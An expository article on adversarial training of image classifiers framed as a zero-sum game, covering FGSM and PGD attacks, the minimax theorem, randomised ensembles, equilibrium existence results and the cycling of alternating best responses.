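# Adversarial training as a zero-sum game between classifier and attacker, and its solution by double-oracle methods

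## Background: the classifier and the attacker as two players

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. It can be treated as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the classifier, the other picks the alterations, and every error is a loss for the first and an equal gain for the second. The classifier player can train several networks, possibly of different architectures, and draw one at random for each input. The attacker can randomise over alterations in the same way. Double-oracle methods are algorithms for finding good random mixtures of choices in games with too many choices to list. They solve a small version of the game, look for each player's best reply to that solution, add the replies to the small game and solve it again.

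### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a change too small to see could change a network's prediction on a test image. They also found that images altered to fool one network were still hard for another with different settings, or even different training data. This limits the benefit of mixing networks, because a mixture helps only where its members do not all fail on the same altered input.

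Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer on input $x$ and $y$ for the correct label. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

$$h(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ has meaning only together with a norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm it caps the change to each pixel, and under the $\ell_2$ norm it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255. For $\ell_2$, *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.4 to 0.8 as typical. A small norm is a convenient stand-in for "a person would not notice", which nobody knows how to define exactly.

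The adversarial risk of a classifier is its expected error rate when the attacker chooses the most damaging perturbation the budget allows for each input. Nobody can compute this for a large network, because that would require searching every allowed perturbation of every image. Experimenters instead run strong attacks and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a named attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is only an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness, because a stronger attack may be found later.

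Salvatore and colleagues tested a conventionally trained network that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Adversarial training has closed much of the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy, though far from all of it. Among the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the public leaderboard RobustBench for this setting, the most robust reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best conventionally trained model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which relate images to text, as highly vulnerable too.

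### Two ways to find a perturbation

The simplest attack in wide use takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ that training minimises, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is typically cross-entropy, a surrogate loss, meaning a smooth quantity that one optimises in place of the error rate. Suppose that near $x$ the loss is roughly linear. Then a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta^\top \nabla_x L$, and with a cap of $\varepsilon$ on each pixel the best plan is to push every pixel the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its own gradient:

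$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. That sum has one term per pixel, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can raise the loss substantially even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the main reason adversarial examples exist. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (on pixel values between 0 and 1) made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

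Of course the loss of a deep network is only roughly linear, and over a larger budget the approximation gets worse. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ the projection that returns a point to the allowed set around $x$ whenever a step has left it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the projection just clips each pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

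PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, since the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients do not lead to.

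### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled inputs. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The order of the two matters. The maximum sits inside, so the attacker moves second: the classifier side commits to weights $\theta$, and the attacker then picks a perturbation for each input with full knowledge of those weights.

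In practice, training alternates between the two. It runs PGD against the current network for each batch of images, then takes a gradient step on the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that this step reduces the outer objective if the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

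*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Its CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. At the same budget, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Training against a weak attacker can leave a classifier defenseless against a stronger one. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training on random noise also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by using a larger network and an objective that weighted clean and FGSM-altered digits equally. In a control run with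 random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%. A random change is on average unrelated to the gradient, so it rarely points in a harmful direction. The classifier has to train against an attacker that responds to it, and Goodfellow and colleagues already suggested viewing their procedure as "learning to play an adversarial game".

The architecture limits how well the classifier side can do in this game. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell as they enlarged the network. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks easily learned to classify unperturbed images. So it makes sense to treat the architecture, along with the weights, as part of the classifier side's strategy.

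Game models of classification predate this work. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam detection as a game and computed a classifier that is optimal given the adversary's optimal strategy. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modelled a spam filter and email senders as players in a Stackelberg game, where a leader (the filter) commits first and a follower (the senders) reacts. The min-max formula has the same order of moves.

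### Payoff tables, mixtures and the minimax theorem

We assume for now that there are finitely many classifiers and attacks, so the game can be written as a table $A$. Each row is a classifier, each column is an attack, and the entry $a_{ij}$ is the error rate of classifier $i$ under attack $j$. The classifier player picks a row to minimize this error rate, and the attacker picks a column to maximize it. A single row or column is called a pure strategy. For the attacker, a pure strategy is a rule that specifies where to move every labelled input.

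A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure ones. If the classifier side draws row $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the attacker draws column $j$ with probability $q_j$, independently, the expected error rate is

$$p^\top A\, q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, a_{ij}.$$

Under the rules in von Stengel's *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022), a player may know the opponent's probabilities but not the strategy drawn from them.

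A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. Against a fixed $p$, any column with the highest expected error is a best response for the attacker. Mixing columns cannot give a higher expected error, since a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(p, q)$ in which each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

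It would seem to matter who has to commit first. If the classifier side commits to $p$ and the attacker then responds, the best guarantee for the classifier side is $\min_p \max_q p^\top A q$. If the attacker commits first, the result is $\max_q \min_p p^\top A q$, which cannot be larger, since the side that responds has more information. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that for finite tables the two are equal:

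$$\min_p \max_q\; p^\top A\, q \;=\; v \;=\; \max_q \min_p\; p^\top A\, q .$$

$v$ is the value of the game. When the entries are error rates, it is the adversarial risk when both sides play optimally. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) shows that the Nash equilibria of such a game are exactly the pairs of strategies that achieve the two sides of this equation, so every equilibrium has the same value.

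The theorem also comes with a method of computation. The classifier side needs the smallest number $v$ for which some mixture $p$ keeps every column at or below $v$:

$$\text{minimise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad (p^\top A)_j \le v \ \text{ for all } j, \quad \textstyle\sum_i p_i = 1, \quad p \ge 0 .$$

This is a linear program, for which fast solvers exist. Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual, and here the dual is the attacker's problem of finding the best $q$. Von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from the duality theorem of linear programming, by which the two optimal values are equal whenever both problems have feasible solutions, as they always do here. All of this requires a finite table. Real networks and images allow infinitely many choices, so a minimax theorem for them needs further conditions.

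### A game with two classifiers

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Inputs are points on a line. An input is 0 with probability 1/2, −1 with probability 1/4, and +1 with probability 1/4. The label is −1 for the input 0 and +1 for the other two. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The two classifiers are $f_1(x) = -x - \tfrac12$ and $f_2(x) = x - \tfrac12$, and each predicts the sign of its output.

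To keep the game finite, we restrict points to the positions −1, 0 and 1. This does not weaken the attacker, since $f_1$ changes sign at −½ and $f_2$ at ½, and any other position is no better for the attacker than one of these three. At the three positions, $f_1$ predicts (+, −, −) and $f_2$ predicts (−, −, +). Without an attack, each has an error rate of 1/4 because each misclassifies one of the two points labelled +1.

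Now let the attacker in. Both classifiers predict − at 0, so moving both +1 points there produces an error on each of them whichever classifier is in use. This costs the classifier side 1/2, and the attacker has no reason to do anything else with those points. The −1 point is less simple. At its home position both classifiers get it right, so the attacker has to move it. Moved to the right, it fools $f_2$ but not $f_1$. Moved to the left, it fools $f_1$ but not $f_2$. That leaves two attacks worth considering, R and L, which differ only in where they send the −1 point:

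| | Attack R | Attack L |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row contains a 1, so an attacker who knows which classifier is in use can make it wrong on every input. Each classifier alone therefore has adversarial risk 1.

No pair of pure strategies is stable here. If the classifier side plays $f_1$, the attacker plays L. The classifier side then prefers $f_2$, the attacker switches to R, and the classifier side returns to $f_1$. With pure strategies only, the error rate is 1 if the classifier side commits first and 1/2 if the attacker does.

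Let the classifier side play $f_1$ with probability $p$ and $f_2$ otherwise. Its expected error is

$$\tfrac12 p + (1-p) = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2} \ \text{ against R}, \qquad p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p}{2} \ \text{ against L}.$$

The two add up to 3/2, so the larger is at least 3/4, and it equals 3/4 only at $p = 1/2$. If the attacker plays R with probability $q$, the same calculation gives $1 - q/2$ against $f_1$ and $1/2 + q/2$ against $f_2$. The smaller of these is at most 3/4, and it reaches 3/4 at $q = 1/2$. With only these two classifiers, the value of the game is 3/4 and both sides must mix evenly.

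Against the even mixture of classifiers, R and L each achieve an error of 3/4 on their own, so the attacker gains nothing by mixing them. Etessami derives the general property that, at equilibrium, every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability earns exactly the value of the game against the opponent's mixture. The attacker still needs to mix so that the classifier has no reason to change its strategy. If the attacker always played R, the classifier could switch to $f_1$ and reduce the error to 1/2.

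The improvement from 1 to 3/4 comes entirely from the −1 point, where the attacker now succeeds half the time instead of always. Mixing doesn't help on the +1 points, because the same perturbation fools both classifiers. This shared weakness is a toy version of what Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013, that perturbations made for one network often fool others.

### Drawing one classifier or averaging them all

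The classifier's mixed strategy in practice is a randomised ensemble, a set of classifiers from which one draws a single member at random for each input. Meunier and colleagues define the adversarial risk of such a mixture $\mu$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\}\big]\Big],$$

where $h_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The maximum stands outside the average over classifiers. The attacker therefore knows the probabilities but has to choose one perturbation before the draw. If the attacker could see the draw first, the even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ would be worth nothing, since each of them alone has adversarial risk 1.

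The more familiar kind of ensemble runs every member on the input and combines the outputs by averaging or majority vote. Pinot and colleagues stress that in a vote the majority overrides the other members, whereas under random sampling each member determines the outcome with its assigned probability. They also report that adaptive attacks, which are designed with the particular defence in mind, had defeated all the voting defences they reviewed. An ensemble that combines outputs by a fixed rule is one deterministic classifier, so it is a single row in the game, and the attacker can respond to it as to any other row.

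With $f_1$ and $f_2$ the two constructions give quite different results. The average of the two functions is

$$\tfrac12\big(-x-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(x-\tfrac12\big) = -\tfrac12$$

at every $x$, so the averaged classifier predicts −1 everywhere. It gets every +1 point wrong and every −1 point right, and no attack can change that. Its error rate is 1/2 with or without an attacker, worse than the random draw on clean inputs (1/4) and better under attack (3/4). Nothing in the 2×2 table hinted at this, because the averaged classifier is a third pure strategy that the table left out, and finding such missing rows is the job of a double-oracle method.

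## Theorems on whether an equilibrium exists and whether ordinary training reaches it

The minimax theorem for finite tables does not automatically extend to real networks and images, where the players have infinitely many choices. Infinite games can lack an equilibrium even when both players may randomise. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, every mixture loses to an opponent who names large enough numbers. In the game between classifier and attacker, whether an equilibrium exists depends on seemingly minor details of the rules, such as whether the attacker is penalised for moving a point.

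### An attacker who pays for each move

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues study classification with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and data spread over the whole input space. A classifier $h$ is the sign of a continuous function, and an attack $\phi$ is a rule that moves each labelled point by at most $\varepsilon$. At first neither side randomises.

If the attacker isn't penalized for moving points, this game can have a pure equilibrium. For example, suppose the two classes are bell curves on a line, with the best boundary midway between them. The attacker moves every point the full distance $\varepsilon$ towards the other class. This brings the curves closer together, but the best boundary is still midway between them, so neither side gains by changing. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as pathological because the attacker moves many points needlessly, including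 some that are too far from the boundary to cross it and others that were already on the wrong side.

They therefore charge the attacker for moving. The payoff becomes

$$R(h,\phi) - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi), \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where $R(h,\phi)$ is the error rate of $h$ under the attack and $\Omega(\phi)$ is either the share of points that the attacker moves or the average distance. With either penalty, and for every $\lambda$ in this range, they prove that no pure equilibrium exists.

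The proof compares the two best responses. Take the penalty on the share of points, and consider the strip where $h$ predicts +1 but a move of length $\varepsilon$ can reach the other side. The attacker moves every +1 point in this strip across the boundary, since a success is worth 1 and costs only $\lambda$. The attacker leaves all other +1 points alone, since moving them would cost $\lambda$ and change nothing. Meanwhile −1 points from the other side cross into the strip. After the attack the strip holds −1 points and no +1 points, yet $h$ predicts +1 there. A best response to the attack would predict −1, so $h$ is not a best response. (The argument needs $h$ to have a boundary. If one class is so dominant that always predicting it is optimal on clean data, the attacker has nothing to do and that constant classifier is an equilibrium.)

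The same reasoning explains why the bell curves behaved differently. There, +1 points from further back moved up and refilled the strip, which kept $h$ optimal. The attacker gains nothing from those moves, so any penalty for moving points, however small, stops them and removes the equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence against a penalised attacker, because once the classifier has adapted to one attack, a different attack is optimal.

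Their second theorem concerns mixtures. Take any classifier $h_1$, let $\phi$ be the attacker's best response to it, and let $h_2$ be the classifier's best response to $\phi$. Draw $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. For the penalty on the share of points, the mixture has strictly lower penalised risk than $h_1$ whenever

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1 .$$

They prove a similar result for the penalty on distance. Since $h_1$ was arbitrary, a mixture of two classifiers can beat any single one.

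The condition on $\alpha$ comes from the attacker's payoffs. Against $h_1$ alone, the attacker gains $1-\lambda$ by moving a point that $h_1$ classifies correctly across the nearby boundary. Against the mixture, the same move fools $h_1$ but not $h_2$, for a payoff of $\alpha-\lambda$. Leaving the point in place yields at most $1-\alpha$, because $h_2$ may misclassify it there. Both payoffs are less than $1-\lambda$. Adding $h_2$ also exposes points further from the boundary, but fooling $h_2$ alone yields $1-\alpha$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$, so the attacker does not move them.

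The attacker can keep using $\phi$ against the mixture, and it still fools $h_1$ whenever $h_1$ is drawn. The attacker's payoff therefore falls by at most $1-\alpha$, which the theorem requires to be smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the theorem covers only mixtures that use $h_1$ more than 99% of the time, and they improve the risk by less than one percentage point. The guaranteed benefit goes to zero as the penalty for moving a point does. The theorem is a reason to try mixtures, as Pinot and colleagues later did with trained networks, but it doesn't predict a large improvement.

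### An attacker who may randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The usual minimax theorems for infinite games require at least one player's strategy set to be compact. Roughly, this means that every sequence of strategies in the set has a subsequence converging to a strategy in the set. The set of all rules for moving points is not automatically compact.

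Meunier and colleagues got around this by having the attacker choose a whole distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ of altered inputs with their labels. Their game again has no penalty for moving inputs. The set of legal choices, $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D})$, contains every $\mathbb{Q}$ that some plan can produce from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ without changing any label or moving any input by more than $\varepsilon$. A plan may send inputs from one point to different places. In the earlier game with $f_1$ and $f_2$, all inputs labelled −1 start at 0, and the attacker can send half of them to the left and half to the right. A rule that gives each point a single destination cannot do this.

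This set is convex, since averaging two legal plans gives another legal plan. Meunier and colleagues prove that it is also compact, in the usual sense of convergence for probability distributions, provided closed balls in the input space are compact (as they are for images). The payoff is the expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\;(x,y)\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big],$$

which is linear in the classifier mixture $\mu$ when $\mathbb{Q}$ is fixed and linear in $\mathbb{Q}$ when $\mu$ is fixed. These are the ingredients a minimax theorem needs, and the result is

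$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D})}\mathbb{E}[\ell] \;=\; \max_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D})}\,\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell].$$

So, as in a finite game, the order in which the two sides commit to their mixtures makes no difference.

The theorem requires the loss to be measurable, to lie between 0 and some finite bound, and to be upper semicontinuous in the input for each fixed classifier. Upper semicontinuity means that where the loss jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump, so the attacker can reach the worst case instead of only approaching it. For two classes, the plain error count meets these conditions if the network's output is continuous and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it meets them only if the network's outputs are bounded.

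An optimal $\mathbb{Q}$ always exists under these conditions, but an optimal $\mu$ may not, so the formula has an infimum on the classifier's side. With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists. With infinitely many, Meunier and colleagues obtain an exact equilibrium if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights, meaning that at a jump it takes the lower value. In all other cases they guarantee only approximate equilibria. For every $\delta>0$, some mixture has adversarial risk within $\delta$ of the value of the game.

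Error counting generally fails the extra condition, because it counts a score of zero as an error, which gives the loss the higher value at its jumps. Suppose that after the attack all the +1 points sit exactly at 0, the −1 points fill the interval from −1 to 0, and the classifier predicts +1 to the right of a threshold. A threshold slightly below 0 classifies almost every point correctly, but moving it to 0 gives every +1 point a score of zero, which counts as an error. The classifier's risk can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. This matters little in practice, because nobody trains networks to arbitrary precision.

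### With two classes, one classifier can match any mixture

The duality theorem holds for any set of classifiers that meets its conditions, but for some sets the best mixture is no better than the best single member. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out when mixing helps. For a labelled point $(x,y)$ and a mixture $\mu$, let $v$ be the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool at that point if the draw were known in advance. Let $m$ be the highest probability of error that any one perturbation achieves. They call the difference $\pi = v - m$ the matching penny gap, after the coin game in which each player wins by out-guessing the other. The adversarial risk of the mixture is then

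$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

For the even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$, the gap is 1/2 at the point labelled −1 and zero elsewhere. Half of the data is at that point, so the average gap is 1/4 and the risk is $1 - 1/4 = 3/4$, as before. By the same formula, a mixture can be worse than its best member. It beats that member only if its average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and their lowest risk.

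Choosing a classifier at random can lower adversarial risk from 1 to 0, the greatest improvement possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show this with a single data point and all linear classifiers whose boundary lies at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from it. The attacker can just reach each boundary, so each classifier alone has adversarial risk 1. But each boundary touches the ball of allowed positions at a different point, so when the boundary's direction is drawn uniformly at random, any one perturbation succeeds with probability 0. A constant classifier that always gives the correct label does equally well, but it isn't in this family.

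With two classes this always happens. Call the classes 0 and 1, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that a random classifier answers 1 on input $x$. For each threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier $h^\alpha$ that answers 1 exactly when $h(x) > \alpha$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

$$R(h) \;\ge\; \int_0^1 R(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\ge\; \inf_\alpha R(h^\alpha),$$

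so at least one threshold does as well as the mixture, up to an arbitrarily small margin where no best threshold exists. For a mixture of finitely many classifiers the first inequality is an equality, and the reason is simple. Suppose the attacker can raise the probability of error at some point of class 0 to at most $s$. Then the attacker can fool $h^\alpha$ there exactly when $\alpha < s$, which is a fraction $s$ of all thresholds. The same count works for class 1. The mixture's risk is therefore the average risk of the threshold classifiers, and the best of them is no worse than the average.

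The even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ illustrates this. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that answers + whenever either member does. The attacker can fool it on every input, so its risk is 1. Thresholds from 1/2 upwards give the classifier that answers − everywhere, which has risk 1/2 and is the averaged classifier missing from the earlier 2×2 table. The average of the two risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the mixture.

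In general, the threshold classifiers of a finite mixture are weighted votes among its members. So for every randomised ensemble with two classes, some weighted vote has an adversarial risk at least as low. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that if the decision regions of a family are closed under union and intersection, randomising over finitely many of its members gains nothing. The set of all measurable classifiers has this property, but linear classifiers don't, because the union of two half-planes is usually not a half-plane. Networks of one fixed architecture generally don't have it either. A vote among ten networks is a larger network that runs all ten on every input, whereas a random draw runs only one. Mixing can therefore still be worthwhile with two classes when the alternative is a single network of the same size as each member.

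This result is compatible with the theorem that a mixture can beat any single classifier, because the two assume different attackers. The threshold argument requires the attacker's moves to be unpenalised. A penalised attacker incurs the full penalty $\lambda$ for an attack that may succeed only some of the time, so small probabilities of error are not worth pursuing. A mixture can exploit this, unlike a deterministic classifier. Muni Pydi and Varun Jog had already shown that an approximate pure equilibrium exists when moves are unpenalised, there are two classes, and the classifier can be any measurable function.

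### With three classes, randomising can be necessary

The threshold argument fails with more than two classes, because one number no longer describes the classifier's random answer. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit the first counterexample to García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. The following version is an illustrative calculation for this report, not a published result.

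Three equally likely points, each with a different label, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1.9, and the attacker can move a point by Euclidean distance at most $\varepsilon = 1$. The attacker can move any two points to the same place, since 1.9 is less than 2, but not all three, because the centre of the triangle is $1.9/\sqrt3 \approx 1.10$ from each corner.

A deterministic classifier gives a single answer at a place where points 1 and 2 can meet, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The same holds for the other two pairs, so at most one of the three points can be safe from attack, and the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that always answers "1" has a risk of exactly 2/3.

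A random classifier can do better. It flips a fair coin between the two labels wherever two points can meet, and gives the point's own label wherever only one point can go. The attacker can make it err on each point with probability at most 1/2, so the risk is 1/2. No classifier can achieve a lower risk, because the attacker can send each point to one of its two meeting places at random. Every meeting place then receives two labels equally often, so any answer there is wrong half the time.

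| | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic classifier | 2/3 |
| Best random classifier | 1/2 |

Two classifiers are enough to build the optimal mixture. Let A answer 1 where points 1 and 2 can meet, 2 where 2 and 3 can meet, and 3 where 3 and 1 can meet, and let B give the other label in each case. The attacker can fool either classifier on all three points, so each alone has risk 1. That is worse than always answering "1", yet the even mixture of A and B has risk 1/2. Choosing networks by their individual robustness can therefore miss the best mixture.

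Randomising helps only when the side is greater than $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ and at most 2. If the side is at most $\sqrt3$, all three points can meet at the centre, and a randomised classifier has risk 2/3, the same as the deterministic one. If the side exceeds 2, no points can meet and the risk is zero.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, developed a general theory for data consisting of separate points. They treat the choice of classifier as a set packing problem, which asks for the most valuable collection of items that do not conflict with one another. Give data point $k$ a probability $w_k$, and let $g_k$ be the probability of a correct answer that the classifier guarantees on it under attack. The best guaranteed accuracy is

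$$\max_{g\ge 0}\ \sum_k w_k\, g_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k\in S} g_k \le 1$$

for every set $S$ of points with different labels that the attacker can bring to one place (a single point counts as such a set). A deterministic classifier has to make each $g_k$ either 0 or 1, while a random one may use fractions. In the triangle the fractional solution is $g_k = 1/2$ for every point. The paper identifies three structural conditions on the data points that are necessary for randomising to help, and constructs distributions where it lowers the risk significantly. Whether real image classes satisfy such conditions at the usual budgets is a separate question.

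### How low the value is for real data

Proving that an equilibrium exists does not determine its value. One way to compute a value is to let the classifier side choose from all possible classifiers, including randomized ones, and find the lowest adversarial risk it can achieve. This risk is a lower bound for any network trained on the same task, whatever its architecture.

García Trillos and colleagues showed how to compute this floor using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible. The attacker tries to move points of different classes to the same places, where no classifier can tell them apart. With $K$ classes this becomes a transport problem with $K$ distributions, one per class, and an optimal attack never needs to bring more than $K$ data points to the same place. The minimax equality holds here too, and the solutions of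 the transport problem and its dual can be used to construct both an optimal classifier and an optimal attack. A hard limit on the size of a perturbation raises questions of measurability. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023), by the same three authors, settled them by proving that optimal Borel measurable classifiers exist.

The amount of computation grows quickly because adding points and classes greatly increases the number of sets $S$ in the packing problem. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-Class Classification with a Test-Time Attacker*, found the exact method too computationally demanding in practice and instead computed ranges for the optimal loss on benchmark datasets. One shortcut is to ignore all sets $S$ above a certain size. This removes constraints, so the computed accuracy can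 only rise and the computed risk can only fall. The result is still a valid lower bound on the optimal risk, but it may be lower than the exact value.

Until recently these methods covered only the error rate, although most networks train on cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended them to a broad class of convex losses that includes cross-entropy. For a finite dataset, the extended version is a convex problem with finitely many unknowns. In small numerical experiments, it gave tighter lower bounds on the adversarial cross-entropy than the earlier theory. As with the error rate, a low bound shows that the data permit a robust classifier, but not that a network of practical size can represent one or that training would find it.

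A floor computed from a sample may also be wrong for the underlying distribution. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with a hard budget in which a tiny error in the data halves the best possible risk, which is the value of the game. Three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the coordinate differences, and $\varepsilon = 1$. The attacker can just move all three points to the origin, so the best possible risk is 2/3. If the third point moves outwards by any amount, the attacker can make only the other two coincide, and the risk drops to 1/3.

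To avoid such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit with a cost that rises smoothly with distance, for example $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. As the sample grows, optimal pairs of classifier and attack then converge, at least along subsequences, to an optimal pair for the true distribution. If the dual problem has a unique solution, the computed risk has approximately normal fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$ around its expected value, where $n$ is the number of samples. That expected value may differ from the true risk. To centre the result on the true value, they have to add noise to the data and study the smoothed problem.

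Their guarantee for a classifier that is optimal on the sample gets much weaker as the dimension grows. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, the bound on its expected excess risk shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many samples. The bound is useless at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 3,072. If the data lie in a set of much lower dimension, that dimension can replace $d$. The bound is an upper limit, so learning may be far faster in practice.

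### Alternating best responses can go round in circles

An existence proof doesn't provide a method for finding the equilibrium either. Adversarial training seems a natural candidate, since each side keeps responding to the other. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) analyses an idealised form in which each side plays an exact best response to the opponent's latest move.

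The classifier is linear, with a weight $w_i$ on each feature $x_i$, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. It minimises a penalty on large weights plus the hinge loss, which is zero for points well on the correct side of the boundary and grows linearly otherwise. Given the label $y=\pm1$, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\,m_i$. The attacker can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Feature $i$ is robust if $|m_i| > \varepsilon$. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

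Suppose a feature has $m_i = 0.01$ and the attacker's budget is 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature positive weight, the attacker shifts it by 0.02 against the label, and its mean becomes $-0.01y$. The best classifier for the altered data gives it negative weight. The attacker then shifts it the other way, which makes the mean $+0.03y$, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of any non-robust feature is never positive twice in a row or negative twice in a row. If there are enough non-robust features, each with a mean below half the budget, and the penalty on weights is large enough, the weights never converge.

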